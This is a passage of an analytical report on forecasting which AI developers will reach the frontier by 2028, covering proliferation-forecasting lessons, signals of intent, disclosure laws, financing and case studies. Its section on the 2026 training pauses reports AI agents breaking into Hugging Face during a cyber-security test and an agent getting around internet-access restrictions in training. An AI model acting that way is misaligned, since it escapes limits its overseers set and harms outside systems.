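Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. He counted an assessment as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated time, or gave it worse than even odds and it didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct. His *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* gives yearly figures, which rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. Events that analysts treated as certain in 1957 and 1958 happened in 6 of 14 cases, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

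Most of the early errors were false alarms, and many concerned friendly countries such as Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from these errors. In 1960 the CIA reviewed the accuracy of its 1958 estimate, and forecasts improved most for countries that the agencies had chosen as intelligence targets in 1958.

He also tests other explanations for the improvement. New spy satellites can't explain it, because they photographed China, India and Israel rather than the allied countries where the estimates improved. Staff turnover is also an unlikely explanation, since eight of the thirteen officials who supervised the 1957 estimate were still there in 1958, and eight in 1960. Nor did the analysts become vaguer, since the share of assessments too vague to score fell slightly, from 25 percent in 1957 to 22 percent in 1960. The argument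 relies partly on ruling out alternatives, and repeated judgements about the same few countries are not independent. But it gives some reason to think that people can learn to read intent if they check their past judgements.

One explanation for the false alarms is that analysts concentrated on capabilities, which they could count, and counting capabilities tends to produce overestimates. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, thinks the vocabulary made this worse. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied the word "proliferation" to nuclear weapons in 1961. Biologists use it for cells that multiply by themselves, so it leaves out the political decision to build a bomb. Pelopidas argues that experts who think in these terms remember the states that surprised them by building a bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by not building one. American intelligence remained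 suspicious of South Africa long after it announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal. Writers on AI have a similar habit when they describe every large company as "in the race", because they assume an intent they ought to check.

An article on Good Authority, a political science site, disputes that overestimates were the norm. It treats the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception and says that American intelligence more typically underestimated nuclear programmes. It also finds that assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes. The two views are probably compatible, because analysts named too many countries that might start a programme but underrated some of the programmes that had started, including the Soviet one. A forecaster of AI developers may well make both mistakes, by expecting too many entrants while underrating Google or DeepSeek.

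### What statistical models add

Political scientists have tried to replace this kind of judgement with statistics. They record facts about each country in each year, such as its wealth, rivals, alliances and nuclear reactors, and look for those that are associated with a weapons programme. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered important. Among other methods, he used cross-validation, which means fitting a model to some of the cases and testing how well it predicts the others. Few of the variables explained much about past decisions, and even fewer improved the predictions.

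In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) built a model specifically to predict proliferation. They looked for "triggers", the conditions under which a country that could build a bomb is most likely to start doing so. This is the right question for AI too, since forecasters want to know what would make Amazon or Oracle use its chips to train its own model. But the triggers may change over time. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) fitted models to one period at a time, tested them on other periods and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted.

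Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, had already explained why such models predict poorly. The start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and researchers rarely check whether other plausible dates would change their results. The data sets also leave out factors that are hard to measure, such as prestige and the power of bureaucracies. AI data have the same defects and cover fewer years. The table of start-ups earlier in this report contains only 18 cases, so a statistical model with more than two or three variables would mostly fit noise.

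Having the means to do something can also weaken the intent to do it. In separate work, Miller finds that people overstate the link between nuclear energy programmes and nuclear weapons. Reactors give a state more of the technical capacity to build a bomb, but they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to a state that wants to keep its power stations running. Cloud companies face a similar disincentive. Amazon and Oracle own enough chips to compete with their largest AI customers, but they have a strong reason not to because they want to keep those customers.

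### Where the comparison fails

AI developers depend on paying customers, and nuclear states do not. A developer's intent can therefore weaken within a year if its revenue does.

Governments treat nuclear weapons as close to taboo, and a state that announces a weapons programme risks sanctions or an air strike. Would-be nuclear states therefore usually deny their intent, and forecasters had to uncover it. An AI start-up that announces a plan to build superintelligence may raise a billion dollars. Founders therefore exaggerate their intent, and forecasters have to discount what they say.

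The third difference is that a bomb of the 1945 design would still work. A state that reaches the nuclear threshold ten years late still has nuclear weapons, but an AI developer that takes ten years to reach today's frontier will be far behind. To keep up, it has to decide every year or so to pay for a much larger training run. These repeated decisions make intent matter more for AI, and they also make it harder to forecast because the developer has more chances to give up.

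The comparison does suggest one reason for restraint to look for. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and American analysts in the 1960s correctly judged that this reduced their interest in a bomb. A company that can buy good models cheaply from OpenAI or download them from Z.AI has a similar reason not to train its own.

### Reading a developer's intent

Economists and political scientists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is one that would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops, or tie its hands by making a public threat that it would be embarrassed to abandon. Similarly, an AI developer sinks costs when it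 pays engineers to prepare a training run, and ties its hands when it signs a contract that obliges it to pay for compute it may not use.

A binding contract can be much stronger evidence of intent than an announcement. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company really intends to build a frontier model. If nine in ten companies that do intend to build one announce such a plan, and so do six in ten of the others, an announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 30 to 39 percent. If six in ten companies that intend to build one sign a binding compute contract worth billions, compared with one in twenty of the others, a contract multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability from 30 to 84 percent. These proportions are invented, and a forecaster would have to estimate the real ones.

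The signs of intent run roughly from weak to strong in this table. The warning times are rough judgements.

| Sign | Warning before a model appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Years | They cost little and attract investors |
| Hiring | One to two years | Researchers may leave or work on products |
| Compute contracts | One to two years | The buyer may be able to cancel or sublet |
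| Chips installed | Six months to two years | The owner may rent them out or serve customers |
| Training runs started | A few months | The developer may abandon the run, and outsiders rarely see it |

The strongest evidence of a developer's intent comes latest. By the time an outsider can confirm that a large training run has started, the model may be three months from release, which is too late for a regulator who needs a year to hire inspectors. A forecaster looking two years ahead has to rely mainly on hiring and contracts.

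Developers' statements are poor evidence of their plans, because they can understate or overstate them. Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI. Later, forecasters who believed his talk of $30 billion of spending credited xAI with far too much compute. Some statements deserve weight, mainly those that go against the speaker's interests. When 01.AI said it had stopped training very large models, outsiders had good reason to believe it, because the company was giving up a claim that had helped it raise money.

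Hiring someone who has run pre-training at a leading laboratory suggests that a company intends to reach the frontier, because such people are expensive and have few other uses. Hiring salespeople and application engineers is weaker evidence, since a company may recruit them to sell anybody's model. Departures can also show that an effort has ended. When the founders of Adept and Character.AI left for Amazon and Google, both companies kept operating, but their efforts to reach the frontier were effectively over.

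Some announced contract sums are options or targets, so a forecaster should read the contracts closely and count only what the buyer must pay for. Contracts can also forbid certain activities, as Microsoft's did.

A chip purchase is stronger evidence that the buyer intends to train a model when the buyer has few other uses for the chips. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so a large order would be strong evidence that it was about to train something. The same order from Oracle would be almost no evidence of this, because Oracle buys chips to rent them out. SpaceXAI used to resemble Safe Superintelligence in this respect, but it now looks more like Oracle because it has rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

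Forecasters can sometimes detect a training run before the developer announces it. Developers test early versions of models on public rankings under other names, as xAI did with Grok-2. Rising electricity use at a site can also be a sign of training, although serving customers uses power too. The absence of these signs is weak evidence against a run at a secretive developer, but stronger evidence if the developer normally publishes.

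### How the law has asked about intent

Governments can require developers to disclose information that forecasters would otherwise have to infer. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The term roughly meant very capable general models that could threaten security. The companies had to describe "any ongoing or planned activities" to train such models. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

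Under a separate rule in the order, anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, had to report its location and total computing power, whatever they planned to do with it. But the order did not explain how a company demonstrates an intent, so it was unclear whether a press release was enough or a signed contract was necessary.

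The Commerce Department replaced the phrase with something easier to check. Its proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have required a quarterly notice from any American company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. It would have required the same of companies that had a large cluster or planned to acquire one. Six months is a sensible window because a company that close to training should already have reserved the chips and settled the budget.

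The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The estimate includes companies that only owned hardware, so it is closer to an upper limit on how many American developers had the means to reach the frontier than to a count of those that intended to. President Trump revoked the order before the department had issued a final rule. Even if the rule had taken effect, companies would have given their answers to officials rather than the public, and Chinese companies training in China would not have had to answer.

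Later laws require firmer evidence of intent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on it, so a plan alone is not enough. The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The legislators reasoned that developers allocate compute in advance and so know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. This gives the Commission a little more warning than the finished model would, but far less than the two years a forecaster would want.

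### Three cases where means and intent came apart

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and release their version to everyone. In February 2022 they published GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. It was one of the largest models anyone could then download, and EleutherAI never trained a larger one from scratch.

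EleutherAI had not built a GPT-3-sized model by 2023, partly because its volunteers relied on donated hardware and a model nine times as large as their biggest would have needed far more of it. But by the time EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023, with sponsors and paid staff, others had achieved its original goal. Meta had released OPT-175B, and an international group of researchers had released BLOOM, another open model of similar size. EleutherAI turned to studying how models work. A forecaster who extrapolated from its models of 3, 6 and 20 billion parameters would have wrongly predicted a GPT-3-sized one by 2023. The mistake would have been to assume that EleutherAI, like a company, wanted the biggest model for its own sake, when its members had wanted an open one to exist.

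Microsoft had enough money and chips to reach the frontier, but its agreement with OpenAI, which let it use OpenAI's models, limited its freedom to build its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has said that the agreement prevented the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as able as people at most valuable work) by itself. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, on about 15,000 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

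Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in October 2025. Their joint announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, says that Microsoft can now pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. Within two weeks, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. The company's hardware had not changed in those weeks, but a forecaster should have raised its probability of reaching the frontier a good deal, because the contract had been the main obstacle.

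Microsoft's own models are still outside the top five in December 2026, 14 months later. That is weak evidence of failure, since even xAI needed 17 months. The more worrying sign is that Microsoft can still sell OpenAI's models, so it doesn't have to commit fully to its own. If it has no model near the best by the end of 2027, a forecaster should conclude that it has the right to build one but doesn't want to enough.

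AMI Labs has money and famous researchers but wants to build something other than frontier models. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded it after leaving Meta in late 2025, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 200,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, enough for a training run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly larger than Grok 4's. By funding alone, AMI Labs looks like Thinking Machines did a year earlier.

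LeCun has said for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reports that he said again in September 2026 that they are "not a viable path". His company, AMI Labs, works on world models instead. Statements are rarely good evidence of intent, but this one is, because LeCun held the view while it was unfashionable and has built a company around it. The probability that AMI Labs will have a frontier model in December 2028, by the one-year-lag criterion, should be 1 or 2 percent. If LeCun is right, the company could become very important, but it would still not meet the criterion, because the Artificial Analysis index tests general-purpose models that work in language.

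### The training pauses of 2026

Intent can also weaken among the leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning.

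OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

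These were real changes of intent, because the companies stopped work they had the means to continue. They were also brief. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eight weeks after the September announcement, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a developer that made no progress for eight weeks would fall about 2 points behind, while a criterion that allows a one-year lag permits a gap of about 14 points. Such short pauses hardly affect a forecast for 2028, except for a developer already near the limit.

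Promises to pause have been a poor guide to actual pauses. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later, it paused part of its training anyway. To predict the next pause, forecasters should probably look first at incidents and the pressure that follows them, and then at safety policies.

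A longer, coordinated slowdown by the leading companies would tend to increase the number of frontier developers, unless governments imposed it on everybody. The best model of December 2027 would be weaker, and others could match it more easily a year later. In September, Amodei called for the leading companies to pace their work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. A single company would have to pause for an unusually long time, perhaps a year, to drop off the list.

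### Weighing intent at two and ten years

A forecast for December 2028 should first use technical capability to rule candidates out, then rely mainly on intent to choose among those that remain. The National Planning Association's list of potential nuclear powers left out the second step, and five out of six of its candidates never built a bomb. The share of capable AI developers that never reach the frontier could be even larger, since the number of organisations that can rent a million H100-equivalents for 100 days grows every year.

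Capability and intent also become harder to separate as the date approaches. A company that is serious about reaching the frontier in 2028 has by now started to sign contracts and hire, so evidence of its capability is also evidence of its intent. Counting the same data centre as both would make the forecaster overconfident. To avoid this, the forecaster can first estimate what a developer could build, then judge intent only on questions the hardware doesn't settle, such as whether the developer will train on its chips or rent them out.

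On that basis, a reasonable estimate is a 95 percent or higher probability that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will still be trying to build frontier models at the end of 2028. The figure for Meta might be 90 percent, since it has reorganised rather than quit after each disappointment. SpaceXAI and Microsoft are nearer 75 percent because, although they have the means, they also have another profitable use for their chips. These figures are judgements and don't cover whether the attempts will succeed.

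Intent is less likely to last over ten years. Of the seven start-ups that came near the frontier within two years of their founding, Inflection and 01.AI stopped competing within another year or so, and the other five are still training general models. Applying Laplace's rule to five out of seven gives a start-up a 67 percent chance of continuing for about two and a half years. If that chance stayed the same, only about 20 percent would still be trying after ten years (0.67⁴ ≈ 0.2). The sample is tiny, and Inflection may have stopped as much for lack of money as for lack of desire. Start-ups that survive their first few years are also probably more durable than average. Even so, 20 to 40 percent is a better starting estimate of the chance that a young laboratory will still be trying in 2036 than the near-certainty its founders express.

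Some candidates have not yet decided whether to pursue the frontier. The historian Jeffrey Richelson wrote that nobody, including the Indian government, could have told American analysts whether India would one day build a bomb. Similarly, nobody at Oracle or in the Saudi government knows whether they will want their own frontier model in 2036, so more information about their present plans would not help much. A forecaster can do better by asking what would push them to decide, such as OpenAI and Anthropic moving to their own data centres or the United States restricting access to its models.

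## Estimating demand and the money it brings

A developer that can and wants to build a frontier model still has to keep paying for it. Customers' payments buy compute, and investors and lenders fund more when they expect future customers. But serving customers also uses chips that the developer could use for training.

### Counting revenue

Anthropic went from relying on investors to covering its compute bill from sales in less than a year. In 2025 it had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and $12.65 billion in operating expenses, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to a Reuters report on the company's prospectus in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Investors covered the difference. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $16.96 billion, according to company figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Epoch AI estimates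 that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter. Israel National News gives about $5 billion, but that may be the increase in compute spending rather than the total, since the article's figure for the first half of the year is nearly $9 billion, or about $4.5 billion a quarter.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to pin down because most of the figures come from leaks. On 29 September, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) near $70 billion. Within two weeks the accepted figure was about $50 billion, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed in November. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, traces the gap to partners' gross revenue, so the higher figure probably included money that resellers of OpenAI's models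 keep. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

Quarterly revenue is safer to compare because it counts past sales. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for OpenAI's figure and warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic is probably ahead, but by less than the $7 billion gap between its reported $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion.

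The table shows which figures companies have published or confirmed and which come from journalists or analysts. Your AI Reference (2026), a minor news site, is the source for OpenAI's March funding round, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) is the source for Anthropic's share sales.

| Developer | Revenue | Capital raised | Compute commitments |
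|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn, July–September 2026 (company) | About $105bn after costs, November 2026 (company) | $518bn over several years (company prospectus) |
| OpenAI | About $10bn, July–September 2026 (press) | $122bn, March 2026; first $11bn of a new round, by November (press) | About $750bn to 2030 (press) |
| SpaceX | Up to $15bn a year in rent from Anthropic alone (press) | $85.7bn, June 2026 (press) | Owns its data centres |
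| Safe Superintelligence | None known | About $8bn since 2024 (analysts) | Priority access to Nvidia's next chips (analysts) |
| Reflection AI | Undisclosed | About $4.6bn since 2024 (analysts) | $150m a month, with 90 days' notice (analysts) |
| Thinking Machines | Undisclosed | Over $2bn since 2025 (analysts) | At least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027 (analysts) |

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft pay for AI out of advertising, retail and cloud services. Forecasters can no longer safely treat their budgets as practically unlimited. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), the four companies and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and all except Microsoft spent more than their operations brought in.

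Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together have about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year in August, according to Epoch AI (2026), so the six Chinese developers may together earn roughly $10 billion a year.

### Borrowing against future customers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders have since provided for the project. They committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and the chips serve as collateral.

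Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs $30 billion of this debt. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing pays 8.5 percent. The lenders without that backing are also repaid last, so Broadcom's support lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 points. Another $15.2 billion is funding five data centres, with Google backing the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. Lenders arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026, so they were betting on future sales. But Broadcom and Google took on the risk because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. A new laboratory that places small orders is unlikely to find such a backer, and nobody yet knows how lenders will behave after a large default.

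Some forecasts have already proved too low about how much AI start-ups can raise. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected training runs in 2030 to need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and thought no start-up could raise that much. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $65 billion in May and about $105 billion in November. Belfield did make an exception for companies in "compute partnerships" with technology giants, which include both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his claim may still hold for laboratories without such a partner.

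Some of this money comes from suppliers. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, with Google and Nvidia accounting for about 77 percent of that. FutureSearch reports that Nvidia also provided $5 billion of the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised. A supplier's investment is weaker evidence of demand than a customer's payment, because some of the money comes back to the supplier as orders.

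Large commitments leave a developer exposed if sales stall. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of compute and cannot cancel most of it. That is more than seven years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*.

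OpenAI is the better test of what happens when growth disappoints. Its revenue this year will be about $35 billion, well short of its $50 billion compute budget. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, puts its cash burn at $45 billion this year and $40 billion in 2027. Those two years would use up about 70 percent of the March funding round. After the revenue figure fell from $70 billion to $50 billion, investors cut the valuation in the new round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and Freedom Bunker says that OpenAI is still struggling to complete the round. So far, disappointing growth has made it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money but has not cut off its funding. The 2027 cash burn projection also assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion, more than twice the November rate.

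### Customers and training runs share the chips

About a quarter of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training, according to a Financial Times report cited in Dagens PS' *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026). Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025 and $4.1 billion on training, which puts the customers' share at about 40 percent. If both figures are right, that share has fallen while Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly.

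Anthropic spent $10 billion on compute last quarter, 25% of it ($2.5 billion) on serving customers, and its revenue was $17 billion. That is nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving customers. The estimate mixes sources and ignores staff and sales costs, but even at half that figure, the revenue from one chip serving customers would cover its own cost and that of two or three others. Over a year or two, a developer with more customers can therefore buy more compute for training.

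Over a few months, rising demand can reduce the compute a developer has for research, because new chips take time to arrive. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents, a quarter of them serving customers and the rest doing research, and its sales double before it can add any. It can move 250,000 chips, a third of those used for research, to serving customers, or it can turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even at record spending. Safe Superintelligence avoids this problem because it has no customers, but it has only its investors' money to pay for training.

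### Who could afford the next run?

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run costing $1 billion in 2027 would cost $3.5 billion in 2028 and about $12 billion in 2029. The leaders have probably passed $1 billion already, so the example probably understates what poorer candidates would have to spend. The table uses today's revenue and funding.

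| Candidate | $1 billion in 2027 | $12 billion in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue (about five days' sales) | Revenue (18 percent of a year's sales) |
| OpenAI | Revenue (about nine days' sales) | Revenue for the run, investors for much of the rest |
| Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft | Other businesses | Other businesses, with some borrowing |
| SpaceXAI | Rent from Anthropic | Most of that rent, or money from its share sale |
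| Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Thinking Machines | Money already raised | Only new funding |
| Mistral | Only new funding (over two years' revenue) | Only much larger funding, probably with state help |
| Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax | Mostly new funding | Only new funding; more than China's six leading firms now earn together |
| Ineffable, AMI Labs, Discovery Loop | Nearly everything they have raised | Not at all, without a round ten times larger |
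| Academic and volunteer groups | Not at all | Not at all |

If the run's cost grows 3.5-fold a year and revenue grows *g*-fold, the run's share of revenue is multiplied by 3.5/*g* each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If that pace held, the run would take a smaller share of revenue each year. If revenue only doubled each year, the run's share would triple by 2029, although its $12 billion cost would still be a small part of either company's revenue.

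The example also leaves out failed runs and experiments. If one run in three failed at the end (an invented rate), a developer would need one and a half attempts on average, raising the cost from $12 billion to about $18 billion. If experiments cost as much again, the total is about $37 billion, excluding staff.

Accounting for other omitted factors would lower the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that growth at the frontier is between 2 and 3.5 times a year, and at the lower rate the 2029 run would cost $4 billion. A developer willing to be a year behind would need 2.8 times less compute, so it could match a $12 billion model for about $4.4 billion.

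The plausible cost therefore ranges from about $4 billion to $37 billion. Google could afford either amount. Safe Superintelligence could cover the low end with the money it has raised, but would need several times as much for the high end. For a laboratory like this, the forecast depends on how fast costs grow and whether investors stay patient.

### Inflection

In the summer of 2023, Inflection AI had nearly everything a forecaster would have looked for. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started it in early 2022 with DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It raised $225 million in its first year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. With Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then one of the largest in the world.

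Inflection trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s, using about 10²⁵ FLOP, and said in November 2023 that the model was the second-best language model in the world, after GPT-4. On 7 March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with only 40 percent as much training compute. Both claims rested mainly on the company's own tests, but few start-ups had come so close to the best models.

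Inflection's product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be a kind and supportive companion. Pi had about six million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. Pi was free, and Inflection earned almost nothing from it.

On 19 March, twelve days after the release of Inflection-2.5, Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would lead its new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and the investors made a modest profit. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses and stopped competing at the frontier.

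Keeping up would soon have cost more than Inflection had. At $2 an hour per chip, its 22,000 H100s would cost about $390 million a year, so its $1.5 billion could have kept them running for nearly four years. At the same price, the 100,000 H100s that xAI installed later in 2024 would cost $1.75 billion a year, more than a free chatbot with six million users could justify.

However, xAI also had little revenue in early 2024 and roughly as many chips as Inflection had planned, yet it raised $6 billion two months after Suleyman left Inflection. Musk could persuade investors that customers would come, and he could offer them X's users. Inflection's backers, including Microsoft, apparently saw a better use for its staff. Suleyman may also have preferred Microsoft's resources to raising more money, so a lack of demand probably isn't the whole explanation. But a forecaster in 2023 could have noticed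 that Inflection had no plausible source for its next few billion dollars.

### Governments as customers and backers

Governments sometimes pay for AI that no commercial customer would choose. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A government that has lost access to a model this way has a reason to pay for a weaker one that nobody else can switch off.

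So far, these governments have paid for much less than a frontier run. In April 2025, India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 1 percent of what a follower will need in 2028. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million. Swiss universities trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer. These projects can produce useful models in languages that American companies neglect, which is mostly what their governments wanted.

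South Korea is more ambitious. In 2025 its government started a contest among five teams, including Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build a model that performs 95 percent as well as the world's best. The budget was about 530 billion won, or roughly $380 million, well short of the cost of a $1 billion training run even if one team received it all. The companies can add their own money, so a forecaster should watch whether LG or SK Telecom buys more chips than the subsidy could cover.

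Governments can also take a stake in a start-up. Britain's Sovereign AI fund joined Sequoia, Nvidia and Google in the $1.1 billion first round of Ineffable Intelligence, which the DeepMind veteran David Silver founded in London in late 2025. FutureSearch calls it Europe's largest seed round and says it is unusual for a government to invest in a laboratory with no product. The stake is weak evidence that Britain will have a frontier developer. Silver wants to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data, so even if they work, they might not appear on a general index for years, and a seed investment doesn't commit the government to pay for later rounds.

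Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, mostly seek returns. Singapore's GIC and Temasek invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That money raises Anthropic's chances without helping any Singaporean developer.

Even the American government is still a small customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about one day of Anthropic's current sales. Government demand should get little weight in a forecast for 2028, except in China, where outsiders can't easily separate it from private investment. It should get more weight in a ten-year forecast, because a single crisis could multiply government spending on AI.

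### Does demand add anything?

Customers may simply buy the best models, in which case a developer's sales add nothing to an estimate of what it can build. Anthropic's prospectus supports this. It describes new releases as driving usage and revenue, and frequent releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Freedom Bunker, citing a Wall Street Journal chart, reports that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after it launched GPT-6. The share fell to the mid-30s as customers responded less warmly to GPT-6.2. Anyone who had followed the models closely could have guessed the direction of both changes.

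But some companies sell well without a leading model. Cognition, which mainly sells an AI agent that writes software, was earning about $900 million a year in September, according to a brief published beside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Mistral, whose revenue is less than half of that, has no model in the top five either. FutureSearch believes Thinking Machines could become a great business without reaching the frontier.

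These companies show that demand doesn't depend only on having the best model. But demand doesn't necessarily lead a company to the frontier, and may lead it away, because a company that profits from other developers' models, or from a cheap model of its own, has less reason to risk billions on a training run. A forecaster therefore needs to know what customers are paying for. Anthropic's customers pay for the newest models, so the company has to keep training new ones, while a customer who wants a convenient coding tool may not care whose model it uses.

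Demand also helps to predict which developers will last. Inflection and xAI had similar resources in early 2024, but only xAI could raise billions more. A single pair of companies supports only a modest adjustment to a forecast. For Google or Meta, whose other businesses can pay for AI development, AI revenue should hardly change a forecast for 2028. For an independent laboratory with a good model and no obvious source for its next few billion dollars, it would be reasonable to lower the probability by ten or twenty percentage points. If the laboratory has already signed for its 2028 compute, the adjustment should be smaller, because the contract already reflects what its backers expect customers to pay.

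## Allowing for investment that cannot be seen

A forecaster who adds up chips, contracts and sales can count only what has come to light. What outsiders miss falls into four kinds:

- Compute and money that a company doesn't disclose. Private firms publish no accounts, and large listed ones report AI together with their other businesses.
- State and military programmes. A government can run its own project or use a company's data centre without announcing it.
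- Models that a developer has trained but not released.
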